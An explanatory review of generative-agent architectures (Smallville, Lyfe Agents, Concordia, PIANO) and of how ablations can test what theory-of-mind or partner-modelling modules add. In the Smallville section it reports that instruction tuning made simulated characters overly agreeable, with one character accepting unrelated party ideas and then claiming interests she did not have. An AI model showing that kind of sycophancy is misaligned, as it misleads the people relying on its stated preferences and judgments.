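# Generative agents that reason about each other: how memory, planning and social reasoning are combined, and what the social part adds

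## What generative agents are and what social reasoning could add

A generative agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop, with a stored memory and steps for drawing conclusions and planning, so that it behaves as a continuing character or actor. The name comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), in which Park, Morris and colleagues filled a simulated town with twenty-five such characters, aiming for believable human behaviour. Other researchers have since placed similar agents in strategy games and simulated homes, where several agents act at once and the outcome depends on all of them.

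Some newer designs include components that represent the other agents, such as a profile of each one or a prediction of its next move. Designers add them because people who work together keep track of each other. But an agent with a decent memory and a plan already does much that looks social, as does an agent that only sees where the others are standing. It is not obvious how much the extra components add.

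As an example, two agents, A and B, have to clear the same kitchen after dinner. Plates go in the dishwasher, leftovers in the fridge, and the pans need washing by hand. Each agent runs its own language model.

### From a language model to an agent

A language model on its own is a function from text to text. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write this function as f(p) → a, where p is the prompt and a is the answer. Nothing carries over from one call to the next, because answering does not change the model's parameters. A second piece of software, which they call the harness, makes the model an agent. The harness builds each prompt, reads the answer, passes on any action it names and keeps a record of what has happened.

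In the kitchen, each turn of the loop starts with agent A's harness writing a prompt that contains the task, a list of permitted actions, and what the agent can perceive (four plates on the table, dishwasher open). The model returns text that ends in an action, such as picking up a plate. The simulator executes the action, then the harness appends the action and the new observation to the prompt and calls the model again.

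Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) formalize this loop in *ReAct*. At step t, the agent receives an observation oₜ and chooses an action aₜ with probability π(aₜ | cₜ), where the context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) is everything the agent has observed and done so far. Their method, also called ReAct, lets the model reason by writing thoughts between its actions. A thought such as "the dishwasher is full, so the pans come next" doesn't change anything in the kitchen, but it is added to the context, where later calls to the model can use it.

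ReAct is a common baseline for an agent with no components for social reasoning. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) has the model write a criticism of a failed attempt and keeps that criticism for the next one. *Voyager* (2023) describes a Minecraft agent that stores working behaviours as program code in a growing library of skills. None of these designs has a separate place for information about a partner. If another agent appears in the prompt at all, it is part of the observation, like any object in the scene.

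A separate memory is useful because the context grows with every step. A context window has a fixed size, and in the standard transformer, the network design behind most language models, the computation needed to process the context rises with the square of its length. Park and colleagues judged in 2023 that a character's whole past could not fit. Windows have grown since then, but models make poor use of long or noisy contexts even when those contexts contain the relevant fact, according to the research that Tran and Kiela (2026) review in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*.

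The remedy is to store the past outside the prompt and retrieve only what matters now. Shinn and colleagues do this crudely, usually keeping one to three self-criticisms. Park and colleagues keep everything in a memory stream, a time-stamped list in plain language of what the agent has observed, concluded and planned. A retrieval step selects the entries relevant to the current situation. Reflection draws general conclusions from recent entries and stores them as new entries, and planning turns the result into a schedule and then into single actions. Memory, reflection, planning and the choice of action make up the agent's *individual layer*, the parts that concern only the agent itself.

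That boundary is not always clear, because part of what looks like attention to a partner may come from general-purpose memory. For example, Agent A's memory stream may record that Agent B started with the pans, and reflection may turn three such evenings into a rule about Agent B. The software treats that rule the same way as a rule about the dishwasher, but it can change where Agent A goes first.

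### Theory of mind

The *social layer* consists of the parts that represent other agents as agents: profiles of them, predictions about them, beliefs about their beliefs, and procedures for taking their point of view. Most of these parts borrow from the psychological concept of theory of mind, which means attributing beliefs, wants and intentions to others to explain or predict what they do.

In the classic test, as van Duijn and colleagues describe it, a boy called Maxi and his mother put chocolate in the blue cupboard. While Maxi is out, his mother eats a piece and puts the rest in the green cupboard. Children are then asked where Maxi will look when he comes home. The right answer is the blue cupboard, because Maxi did not see his mother move the chocolate. In the original 1983 study, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds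 and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds.

The same thing can happen to the two agents. Agent B puts the scissors in the left-hand drawer and leaves the room, and Agent A moves them to the right-hand drawer. If Agent A keeps a single record of the world, it will expect Agent B to look in the right-hand drawer. This error is called egocentric projection, which means assuming that another agent shares one's own beliefs or desires. To avoid it, Agent A needs a separate record of what Agent B has had the chance to see.

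Passing the Maxi test is weak evidence that a language model can reason about what others believe. The story and its answer are all over the internet, and small changes, such as giving the cupboards transparent doors, sharply lowered the scores of earlier models. Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that the best current models answer about as well as people on a range of newer tests, but not on items designed to expose weaknesses.

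Good answers also do not guarantee good actions. In *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer and colleagues (2024) distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict another agent's mental states or behaviour, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that prediction. They give the example of a rock-paper-scissors player that correctly states that its opponent always plays rock, and then plays scissors. In the kitchen, Agent A would predict that Agent B is about to load the dishwasher and then walk to the dishwasher with a stack of plates. The evidence comes from simple matrix games, in which a small table gives the payoff for each pair of moves, played against very simple partners. It shows that either ability can be good while the other is poor. It is less clear how often this happens in richer settings,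 and van Duijn and colleagues cite a coordination benchmark on which models that played badly also answered badly when asked about joint plans.

### Four things that "social" can mean

An experiment with several agents can be social in four ways. Agent B may be present but noticeable to Agent A only through the effects of its actions, such as missing plates. Agent A may also see Agent B, so that its observation includes a line about what Agent B is visibly doing, such as carrying a pan. The two may be able to talk about where things are or who will do what. Finally, Agent A may explicitly model Agent B, for example by predicting Agent B's next action before choosing its own.

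Extra agents, observation, communication and explicit modelling of a partner could each improve the result without the others. Two agents can carry more plates than one. If Agent A sees Agent B holding the last pan, A has no reason to search for it and can leave it alone without modelling B's intentions. A message that the pans are done saves a walk to the sink. Only explicit modelling involves a social layer, so only a gain from modelling is evidence that such a layer helps.

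Most evaluations switch on several of these at once, as Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) complain in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*. Their experiment controls each one separately. A simulated human and a robot, each with its own ReAct planner, work through 1,000 household tasks, such as moving plates from a dining table to the kitchen. The first switch lets an agent see its partner's visible activity when both are in the same room. The second merges what the two know about the positions and states of objects. This is a limited form of communication that never carries plans or intentions and doesn't tell the receiver where a fact came from. The third makes the planner predict its partner's next action before choosing its own. The team tested all eight on/off combinations with four language models.

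It is hard to add only a social part to an agent, and even these switches add a little more. The switch for seeing the partner also shows the agent whatever objects the partner has in view at that moment. The switch for prediction adds a description of the partner's tools to the prompt, so some of its effect might come from knowing what the partner *can* do, as Szlatincsán and colleagues point out.

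### What a fair test holds fixed

The standard way to measure what a part contributes is an ablation, which removes that part and leaves the rest unchanged. Yao and colleagues did this with ReAct. On a set of fact-checking problems, the full method scored 60.9%, compared with 58.9% without the thoughts and 56.3% without the actions. On questions that require combining several Wikipedia passages, it scored 27.4%, better than acting alone (25.7%) but worse than reasoning alone (29.4%). The value of a part therefore depends on the task, so a single number for what reasoning adds would be misleading.

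What an ablation shows also depends on which component it removes. Shinn and colleagues' agent could have improved merely because it saw its previous attempt again, so they tested a version that kept the last attempt in memory but wrote no self-criticism. The full version still learned better, by 8 percentage points. Other researchers varied the components of ReAct's prompts. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's success in text-based household games mainly to the similarity between the worked examples in the prompt and the task, rather than to the interleaving of thought and action or the content of the thoughts. A social layer also adds prompts and worked examples, so any improvement they cause could be wrongly credited to social reasoning.

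To show what a social layer adds, then, a comparison has to delete the layer and hold at least three other things fixed. The language model is the easy one to fix. Both versions of Agent A need the same model, because a stronger one may remember, plan and predict better all at once. Both versions also need to face the same Agent B.

A more common problem is that the agents being compared use different numbers of model calls. In *Hypothetical Minds*, a design by Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), a theory-of-mind module writes guesses about another agent's strategy and scores them by how well they predict its behaviour. With the default settings, each use of the module takes eight model calls until a guess predicts well enough, and two calls afterwards. An agent that picks its plan in one call differs from this one in both theory of mind and the amount of computing used to plan.

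How large that second difference can be is clear from research on teams of language models that answer questions together. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, splits the apparent gain of a team into two parts:

p(team) − p(single) = [p(team) − f] + [f − p(single)]

Here p is accuracy, and f is the best accuracy achievable with the same resources but no communication. The first bracket measures coordination, and the second measures the gain from extra computing alone, for example from sampling several answers and taking a majority vote. In one earlier study that *PACE* re-analyses, a plain vote over five agents' opening answers, taken before any debate, scored 0.747, compared with 0.715 for debates among the five and an average of 0.670 for single runs. Across the studies in the audit, teams beat a single run in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the single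 model could sample repeatedly.

The number of agents understates how many tokens a debate uses, because agents also read each other's messages. If K agents debate for T rounds and each reads the others' latest messages, the run uses as many tokens as KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r independent samples, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one sample. For five agents and two rounds, with prompts and answers of equal length, that makes 20 samples, so a fair baseline also gets 20. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi adds a rule that carries over well to social layers. A gain counts only if the baseline used at least as many tokens as the method being tested, and a failure to gain counts only if the baseline used no more.

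Tran and Kiela gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same number of tokens for reasoning. They report that on questions with several linked steps, the single agent was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except the smallest, which left almost no room for reasoning. They base their explanation on the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M a message that another agent composes from C. Then I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), where I measures how much one thing reveals about another, so rewriting C as a message can lose information about the answer but never add any.

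Agent A may still have reason to pay attention to Agent B, because the theorem assumes a single agent that can read everything, and Agent A cannot see into the pantry where Agent B has just been. *PACE* states that communication can add information only if some agent holds evidence about the answer that the shared context lacks. Even then, the agents have to pass the evidence on and use it properly. Majority voting also doesn't apply to who picks up a plate, so in the kitchen the baseline would have to use its extra calls for something else, such as longer planning.

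The same inequality does apply to partner models, and it explains why information is the third thing to hold fixed. If Agent A predicts Agent B's next move from its own memory and observations, the prediction contains no new facts about the kitchen. It can help only by doing computation that the language model would otherwise not have done. If the prediction draws on the simulator's true state, or comes with a list of Agent B's tools, the social layer is supplying facts that the baseline should receive too. *Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph* (2026) examines the same distinction for belief graphs, which are structured records of what each agent knows. On one task, accuracy never exceeded 20% with prompts alone, even when they included the graph. It reached 100% when a conventional program used the graph to compute a short ranked list of actions and restricted the model to that list. The benefit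 on that task came from the program's computation.

Testing what social reasoning adds requires comparing two versions of Agent A that have the same language model, view of the kitchen, messages and number of model calls, but only one of which explicitly represents Agent B. The test is whether that version acts differently and whether the kitchen gets cleared any better.

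## Memory, reflection and planning: how much social behaviour they produce alone

Agents with only memory, reflection and planning can spread news, get to know each other and turn up at a party. The best-known evidence comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues ran for two game days on GPT-3.5, the language model then behind ChatGPT. Later simulations reuse its design, including GovSim, in which agents draw on a shared resource.

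Each character starts as a paragraph of text, which the software splits at the semicolons and stores as separate memories. John Lin, who works at the pharmacy, begins with memories of living with his wife Mei and his son Eddy, and of thinking that his neighbour Sam Moore is a kind man. The researchers therefore wrote some of the town's social life before any of the characters met.

### Storing and retrieving memories

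At every time step, the game server sends each character a description of the people and objects within visual range, and these observations go into the character's memory stream. Each entry contains a sentence and the times it was created and last retrieved. Observations about objects, such as "The refrigerator is empty", have the same format as observations about people, such as Maria Lopez studying for a chemistry test.

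To decide which entries go into a prompt, the software scores all of them against a query that describes the current situation:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Recency is 0.995ʰ, where h is the number of game hours since the entry was last retrieved. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives each entry when it is created, where brushing one's teeth is a 1 and a break-up is a 10. Relevance measures how close the entry is in meaning to the query, using the cosine similarity between their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). The software rescales each quantity so that the lowest value among the entries is 0 and the highest is 1. All three weights are 1. The top-scoring entries that fit into the context window go into the prompt.

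Suppose that Agent A, back in the kitchen, sees Agent B at the sink, and the query is "Agent B is washing a pan". Agent A's stream holds three entries, with invented numbers:

| Memory | Hours since retrieval | Recency (rescaled) | Importance (rescaled) | Relevance (rescaled) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dishwasher is open | 1 | 0.995 (1.00) | 1 (0.00) | 0.30 (0.00) | 1.00 |
| Agent B started with the pans | 24 | 0.887 (0.48) | 3 (0.33) | 0.80 (1.00) | 1.81 |
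| Agent B broke the glass bowl | 48 | 0.786 (0.00) | 7 (1.00) | 0.50 (0.40) | 1.40 |

The middle entry's rescaled recency is (0.887 − 0.786) / (0.995 − 0.786) = 0.48. If the prompt has room for two entries, it will contain Agent B's habit and Agent B's accident but not the dishwasher, although that is the most recent memory.

With a decay factor of 0.995, an entry still has 79% of its original recency score after two days. Rescaling stretches that small difference over the whole range from 0 to 1, so recency can count for as much as relevance in a two-day simulation. Retrieval also resets an entry's recency score, so memories that have been retrieved before are more likely to be retrieved again.

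### Reflection and planning

Retrieval alone gives poor answers to questions that require generalizing. When Park and colleagues asked Klaus Mueller, a student, which acquaintance he would choose to spend an hour with, the version with only raw observations picked Wolfgang, his dormitory neighbour. Wolfgang appeared most often in the memory stream, but the two only passed each other. The version with reflection picked Maria, who shares Klaus's interest in research.

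Reflection starts when the importance ratings of the latest events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. The language model receives the 100 most recent memory entries and proposes three questions that those entries could answer. One question for Klaus was about his relationship with Maria. Each question serves as a retrieval query, and the model writes five insights from the results, citing the supporting entries by number. The insights are added to the memory stream with pointers to their evidence. Later reflections can draw on earlier ones, so a character can move from single observations to fairly abstract claims about itself or someone else.

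Planning keeps behaviour consistent over time. Without it, the character Klaus had lunch at 12:00, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00. The model first outlines the day in five to eight chunks, using a summary of the character and of its previous day. It then divides these chunks into hour-long blocks, and the blocks into steps of five to fifteen minutes. For Eddy Lin, a music student, an afternoon of composing becomes an hour of brainstorming and, later, a snack at 4:00 and a short walk at 4:05. The agent can retrieve plans alongside observations and reflections.

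The planning prompt has no slot for other people's intentions. Another person can still affect the plan if a memory mentions them, such as a memory of being invited to a party.

### Where other people enter

Characters can also abandon a plan. At each time step, the software gives the model the latest observations and asks whether the character should react. In one example, John comes home early and sees Eddy walking in the garden. The software retrieves memories with two queries, one about John's relationship with Eddy and one about Eddy taking a short walk. The model writes a short summary of the results: Eddy is John's son, has been working on a composition for his class, and likes to walk in the garden when he is thinking about music. It then uses this summary to suggest that John ask about the composition, and the software rewrites John's plan from that moment on.

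The conversation works the same way. The model writes John's opening line from his summary of Eddy. Eddy's software treats that line as an event, retrieves Eddy's memories of his father, and has the model write a reply from those memories and the dialogue so far. The two take turns until one of them ends the conversation.

*The Role of Summarization in Generative Agents* (Feng, Feng and Qin, 2023) describes most of these modules as kinds of text summarization and calls John's few sentences about Eddy an "observed entity summary". The entity can be an object, such as an easel, as well as a person. Smallville has no module that predicts what Eddy will do next or keeps track of what he has and hasn't seen. (Project Sid, a later set of simulations in Minecraft, does add a part for tracking other agents.) Each character has its own memory stream and its own map of the town, which goes out of date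 when the character leaves an area. Characters can therefore hold false beliefs, but nothing in the software marks Eddy's beliefs as possibly different from John's.

Smallville does contain some social reasoning. Before Eddy replied to his father, John, the summary of Eddy's memories included the belief that John knew Eddy was working on a composition. Ordinary retrieval and summarization produced this belief about what someone else knows, and the language model may well do more of this reasoning inside a single call. But Smallville has no separate component for social reasoning that one could switch off.

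### What the ablation measured

Park and colleagues tested the components by interviewing the characters at the end of the two days. The interview had twenty-five questions, five each about self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions to unexpected events, and reflections. Each of 100 evaluators watched a replay of one character's life and ranked five answers to the same question from most to least believable. One answer came from the full architecture, three from versions without access to some of the memory stream, and one from a crowdworker who had watched the replay and answered in the character's voice.

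 TrueSkill, a generalization of the Elo ratings used in chess, turned the rankings into scores.

The full architecture scored 29.89. It scored 26.88 without reflection, and 25.64 without reflection or planning. The human-written answers scored 22.95, and the version with no access to the memory stream scored 21.21. Every difference was statistically significant except the one between the last two.

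Park and colleagues also express the gap between the best and worst versions as an effect of about eight standard deviations. These standard deviations are TrueSkill's uncertainty about each rating, which shrinks with more rankings, so they don't describe how much individual answers varied. The human condition is also a modest baseline. Park and colleagues wanted a basic level of competence, so they recruited one worker per character and replaced four sets of answers that fell below that level.

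The scores are limited evidence about behaviour, because Park and colleagues measured how believable the answers were and never ran a town of characters without reflection. All versions answered from memories that the full architecture had gathered, since separate simulations would have drifted apart and become hard to compare. They expect this to understate the true differences between versions. They also removed components cumulatively, so they tested no version that reflects but doesn't plan.

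Some interview answers show general-purpose memory supporting social reasoning. Maria was asked what she might give Wolfgang for his birthday. Without the reflection component, she said she didn't know what he liked, despite many conversations with him. With it, she suggested books or software for mathematical music composition, an answer that relies on something very like a partner model.

No condition in the ablation removed social reasoning, because it was not a separate component. The ablation therefore measures what the individual layer contributes to believable answers, including answers about other people, but cannot measure what a social layer would add.

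### News, acquaintances and a party

Park and colleagues ran the full town only once, with every component switched on. At the start, only Sam knew he was running for mayor, and only Isabella knew she was planning a Valentine's Day party. Two days later, eight of the twenty-five characters knew about the candidacy and thirteen knew about the party. The researchers traced each character's claim to know the news to a conversation in its memory stream, and found that none of the claims was invented.

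They measured acquaintance by asking every character about every other one. The density of the resulting network is

η = 2|E| / (|V|(|V| − 1))

where |V| is the number of characters and |E| the number of pairs who know of each other. It rose from 0.167 to 0.74. With twenty-five characters there are 300 possible pairs, so the number who knew of each other went from about 50 to about 222. This is a low bar for a relationship, since knowing of someone may take no more than one chat in the park.

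The party is the more demanding test, because a guest has to hear about it, remember it, and plan to be at the café at the right time. The researchers gave Isabella the intention to hold the party and Maria a crush on Klaus, but they did not script what followed. Isabella invited people and decorated the café with Maria's help, and Maria asked Klaus to come with her. Five of the twelve invited characters came. Of the seven who stayed away, three said they had a conflict, including a painter who was preparing for a show. The other four said they were interested but never put the party into their plans for the day.

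Several failures came from the individual layer. Tom retrieved a memory of agreeing to discuss the election with Isabella at the party, but not the memory of hearing about the party, so he knew what he had to do there but doubted that it was happening. Other errors look more like missing social knowledge. Some characters walked into an occupied dormitory bathroom because they assumed that such bathrooms have room for several people. Park and colleagues suggest renaming it a "one-person bathroom", which changes the world's description and doesn't require characters to reason about whoever is inside.

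Some of the apparent cooperation may come from the language model itself. Park and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made the characters too agreeable. Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion for her party, even a Shakespeare reading or a networking event that had little to do with her character, and she eventually said that she was very interested in literature. Characters who seldom refuse will probably fill a party more easily than real people would, whatever architecture they run on.

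There was no second town for comparison, so we cannot tell which component made the news spread. Conversation was clearly necessary, since the news was traced through it. We don't know whether reflection or detailed planning was also necessary. The results do show that agents can pass on information and arrange to meet without any module for modelling minds, so neither behaviour is evidence of such a module.

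### A murder that nobody can solve alone

A stricter test is a problem whose solution lies in someone else's memory. *Lyfe Agents* (Kaiya, Naim and colleagues, 2023) sets one in a simulated Japanese town. Francesco has killed Ahmed, a business rival, and Dmitri saw Francesco leave the hotel with a bloody knife. A police officer has to find the killer by talking to people. Francesco is trying to get away with it, some of the others are his friends, and Dmitri seems an unreliable witness because Ahmed had taken his girlfriend. After fifteen minutes of interaction, the officer named Francesco as the main suspect more than 60% of the time, even with nine agents.

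The agents have no module for other people's beliefs. They differ from Smallville's characters in three parts of the individual layer:

- **Self-monitoring** keeps a running summary of recent events, which the model rewrites in the background with an emphasis on what is new or relevant to the agent's goal.
- **Summarize-and-Forget memory** groups similar recent memories, summarizes each group before moving it to long-term storage, and deletes old entries that closely resemble new ones.
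- **Option-action selection** commits the agent to an activity, such as talking, until time runs out or the conversation becomes repetitive. The agent doesn't have to choose an activity again at every step.

Removing self-monitoring or replacing the structured memory with a plain list sharply lowered the officer's success rate, even though both reduced versions still had the language model and could search their memories by meaning. Removing option-action selection did not improve the results and made each step considerably more expensive, so the main reason to keep that component is cost. Removing it also shortened the average conversation from about 70 seconds to 24.

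The self-monitoring result may slightly overstate how much self-monitoring helped during the investigation. Before each interview, the full agents wrote a new summary of the memories most relevant to the question. The version without self-monitoring also lacked this summary, so part of its deficit may have arisen in the interview.

Even so, a higher score on a social task does not imply better reasoning about other people. Finding the murderer is a highly social task, but the components that helped in this experiment were those that kept track of the agent's own goal and tidied its own memory.

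The individual layer often failed in a harder version, in which Dmitri sees Francesco leave the hotel in a hurry but sees no knife. The officer named Francesco in only a third of the interviews. Dmitri named Francesco every time before the simulation but only two-thirds of the time afterwards, so talking to the others had weakened a correct belief. In one run, the doctor and the postman accused each other. A record of who has a motive to lie might have helped, but Kaiya and colleagues did not test one.

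Combining two people's knowledge was harder still. In another scenario, Marta has a pain she cannot name. The doctor can diagnose it and knows that a certain leaf treats it, and the florist grows the plant without knowing what it is good for. In four of seven trials with only these three agents, the doctor gave the right diagnosis in at least one of three interviews. The florist worked out how to help in two of the trials.

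Relationships can also influence decisions when they exist only as text in memory. Kaiya and colleagues had eight simulated students choose a school club. Yi knew little about anime but had a crush on a boy who liked it, and she chose the anime club about 60% of the time. Her best friend Fatima, who had no initial interest in anime, chose it 56% of the time. Aaliyah, who also began without a preference, chose it 22% of the time. The pattern fits social influence, but the experiment had no version without the friendship, and the students could talk to anyone they met.

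### Better planning and better training

*AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a far larger society, a public online world where tens of thousands of such agents study, work, manufacture goods and trade. The planner splits a long-term goal into parallel branches, such as education, production and social contact, divides each branch into smaller tasks, and merges the results into one list of actions. The software then simulates the list against the rules of the world and repairs steps that would fail. Other agents affect these plans largely through shared conditions such as market prices, which change with every trade.

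To find out what the planner contributes, Fan and colleagues compared it with a single-branch version and a version that kept the branches but skipped the division into smaller tasks. They ran each version with 80 agents.

| Task and measure | Full planner | Single branch | No division into tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced production: education score | 20.90 | 6.39 | 4.10 |
| Wealth and study: education score | 125.34 | 103.63 | 158.48 |
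| Exploration: different actions tried | 66.01 | 65.43 | 42.06 |
| Making chips: chips produced | 6.14 | 6.15 | 5.60 |

The full planner's value, like that of ReAct's thoughts, depended on the task. It did best where goals competed for the same time and materials. In the production task, its agents studied far more than the others while holding about as many valuable goods. When the goal was to earn and study, agents that did not break the goal into tasks learned more. Fan and colleagues explain that studying has no prerequisites in this world, so breaking it down takes time and gains little. For making chips, the differences were not statistically significant.

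The agents in AIvilization keep something close to partner models. After a conversation, an agent updates its record of their relationship and its impression of the other agent. One profile lists a best friend and work partner, and notes that sustained cooperation has strengthened their trust. Fan and colleagues call social interaction the engine of an agent's development. But none of their ablations removed these records, and all four tasks measure what an individual agent earns, learns, makes or tries.

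Another way to improve an agent is to train its language model without changing its architecture. *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (Gao, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) does this for Smallville-style agents. It used 30 social events, each with four to eight agents, in which the host knew nearly all the details and the guests knew only some. Whenever a module of certain agents had to produce an output, such as a plan, an importance rating or a line of dialogue, GPT-4o offered three candidates, and a human annotator picked the best one or wrote another. Eight software engineers produced 57,239 pairs of preferred and rejected outputs this way in four weeks.

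Gao and colleagues then trained three small open models in two stages. They first used supervised fine-tuning to train the models to reproduce the preferred outputs, then direct preference optimization to make them favour those outputs over the rejected ones. Two larger language models graded the agents' behaviour on ten new events from 1 to 5. Most of the gain came from the first stage. For the smallest model, the grade for doing things at the right time rose from 1.71 to 2.76 after fine-tuning and fell to 2.70 after the second stage. Human-controlled agents scored 3.07.

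With one of the models, training also raised the share of time agents spent coordinating the event from 8% to 36%, and the share they spent taking part in it from 2% to 13%. In one event, Isabella was supposed to host a coffee tasting. Before training, she invited nobody, another agent spread wrong details, and no one came. After training, she told people about it, they told others, and most of the participants attended.

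Importance ratings, which Smallville's retrieval formula uses directly, were a weakness. GPT-4o's top choice among its three candidate ratings matched the annotator's only 29.3% of the time, slightly below chance. But replacing only the component that rates importance barely helped most models and made some grades worse. Good retrieval helps little if the model then plans badly or says the wrong thing.

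These results are uncertain because language models did the grading and only one annotator judged each step, which leaves agreement between annotators unmeasured. They still matter for judging social layers, because coordination changed a lot when a better-trained model ran the same modules. If a weak model fails to send invitations, an added social module might prompt it to send them, and researchers might then credit the module with an improvement that ordinary training could also have produced. The training may also have taught the models to consider what others don't know, since the annotators were choosing what to say and do in situations where others lacked information. Gao and colleagues did not test whether the trained agents had become better at predicting what others know or will do.

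## Keeping a record of other agents and acting on it

Smallville's characters had to rebuild their picture of a neighbour from raw memories at every meeting. Some later designs store that picture separately. In the simulated society of *Emergence World* (2026), each agent keeps a record for every other agent, which contains labels for alliance, conflict and trust, and a history of recent interactions. An agent can then resume a relationship after a long gap without having to reconstruct it.

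A stored record affects an agent's next action only if it is included in the model call that picks that action. Two architectures, Concordia and PIANO, include it in different ways.

### Concordia: components that write the prompt

*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) introduced Concordia, a software library for simulations with generative agents. Agents state in plain language what they are trying to do, such as making breakfast. A program called the Game Master, named after the narrator in tabletop role-playing games, determines what happens and what each agent observes. It also tracks quantities that must stay consistent, such as money, and can block a purchase that an agent cannot afford.

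Concordia's design starts from three questions that, according to the social scientists March and Olsen, people seem to answer when they act: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does such a person do in such a situation? Concordia divides the task of answering them among components, each covering one aspect of the agent or its circumstances, such as its identity, plan or finances. Each component queries the agent's long-term memory, usually has the language model summarize or reason about the results, and keeps the outcome as a short text.

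The agent alternates between two sampling steps:

aₜ ∼ p(· | fᵃ(zₜ))

zⁱₜ₊₁ ∼ p(· | fⁱ(zₜ, mₜ))

Here p is the language model, mₜ is the long-term memory including the newest observations, and zₜ is the set of the components' current texts. In the first step, the function fᵃ turns those texts into a prompt, in the simplest case by joining them together. The model then samples the action aₜ. In the second step, fⁱ builds a query from the memory and the current texts, and the model's answer becomes the new text of component i. Components can update at different rates, and some, such as a hunger component that counts calories, can run on ordinary code.

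In the kitchen, Agent A might have three components. One describes the situation (plates on the table, dishwasher open), another contains the plan (clear the table first), and the third describes Agent B, who usually washes the pans and is walking to the sink. Concordia joins the three texts and prompts the model for Agent A's next action, which might be to load the plates into the dishwasher.

The memory mₜ does not appear in the first equation, so a memory of Agent B can influence the action only if some component has included it in its text. This makes the social layer easy to find and delete, but deleting it may change other parts of the agent. The planning component may have used the text about Agent B, in which case the plan changes too. The agent also loses a model call and part of its prompt. The situation component may start retrieving memories of Agent B, which would hide some of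 the effect of removing the layer.

*Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (2025) describes Concordia's later design, in which each agent has exactly one acting component that collects the texts of all its other components. Researchers have used the library for a contest between cooperative agents and for experiments that vary the components. In one of those experiments, *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), the base agent decides what to do from a summary of its observations and an assessment of the situation. The "social" agent adds a persona and a theory-of-mind component. Because these two components are added together, a difference between the two versions of the agent cannot be attributed to theory of mind alone.

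### PIANO: parallel modules and one controller

Minecraft keeps running while an agent thinks, so the agents in *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024) use an architecture whose modules run at the same time and at their own speeds. It is called PIANO, for Parallel Information Aggregation via Neural Orchestration. Its ten modules include memory, talking, goal generation, skill execution and social awareness, which interprets social cues from other agents. All of them read from and write to a shared store called the Agent State. Reflexes use small, fast neural networks, while slower deliberation uses a language model.

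Running modules in parallel can make an agent say one thing and do another. Suppose Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe, and her talking module produces the reply "Sure thing!" while the module that chooses her actions sends her off to explore. Bob may then try to mine with a pickaxe he never received. The mismatch is accidental, because Abby's words and action come from separate model calls and neither call includes the other's result. A single call that produced both would solve this, but Ahn and colleagues argue that it would not scale to agents that also have to control their gaze, facial expression and limbs.

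In PIANO, a single module, the Cognitive Controller, makes all high-level decisions. It receives only a selected part of the Agent State and broadcasts each decision to the other modules. For example, if it decides that an agent named Abby should give Bob the pickaxe, the talking module generates her reply with that decision in its prompt, and the action modules carry the decision out.

The narrowing also lets the designers control how much an agent attends to others. Ahn and colleagues note that they can make an agent highly sociable by ensuring that social information always reaches the controller. An agent that takes others into account may therefore do so because its designers reserved space for social information in the controller's input. None of the reported ablations removes the controller, so they don't show how often it prevents mismatches like Abby's.

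Some of PIANO's clearest gains don't depend on other agents. When 25 agents started too far apart to meet, they collected an average of 17 kinds of item in half an hour. They collected fewer without the action awareness module, which compares the result an agent expected with what actually happened. Without this check, an agent that wrongly reports eating a bagel may later read that report and stop looking for food.

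### What changes without the social modules

Ahn and colleagues ran five tests relevant to whether agents keep track of others and act on what they learn. The agents used GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time.

| Test | Agents | Runs | What was measured | Version without social modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing feelings | 1 agent, 3 speakers | 4 | Sentiment of the agent's summaries | Yes |
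| Likeability | 50, for over 4 hours | Probably 1 per version | Sentiment of summaries, compared with personality | Yes |
| Roles | 30, for 20 minutes | 3 per version | Roles inferred from stated goals | Yes |
| Food sharing | 1 chef, 4 hungry characters | 6 | Food given to each character | No |
| Taxes | 29, for 20 minutes | 4 per condition | Share of inventory paid | Only with other modules also removed |

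In the first test, an agent sat in a room with three characters, Lila, Noah and Ethan, whose attitudes to it changed during the conversation. Lila's messages were affectionate, then annoyed, then affectionate again. The agent wrote summaries of all three characters, and a language model scored each summary from 0 (hate) to 10 (love). The scores followed the changes in the characters' feelings only when the agent had social awareness.

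The likeability test used a larger society of fifty agents with different personalities. They lived in Minecraft for twelve game days and were free to choose whom to talk to. A language model rated each agent's "true" likeability from its personality description. It then used the same prompt to rate how likeable the agent seemed in the summaries that other agents had written about it.

Among agents whom at least five others had described, the two ratings correlated at 0.81 with the social modules and 0.62 without them. The slope of the fitted line was 0.37 with the modules and 0.16 without them. The perceived rating on that line starts at 4.3 for the least likeable possible agent in both cases, and rises to 8.1 for the most likeable with the modules but only 5.9 without them.

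The results support a weaker claim than Ahn and colleagues' conclusion that accurate judgment depended on the social modules. Agents without the modules still reached a substantial correlation of 0.62, so they were also picking up real differences in personality. When the comparison includes every agent described by at least one other, the correlations are almost equal, at 0.65 and 0.61, though the slope still halves without the modules. The modules' most consistent effect was to make opinions more extreme. They seem to have improved the ordering of agents mainly among those that many others knew.

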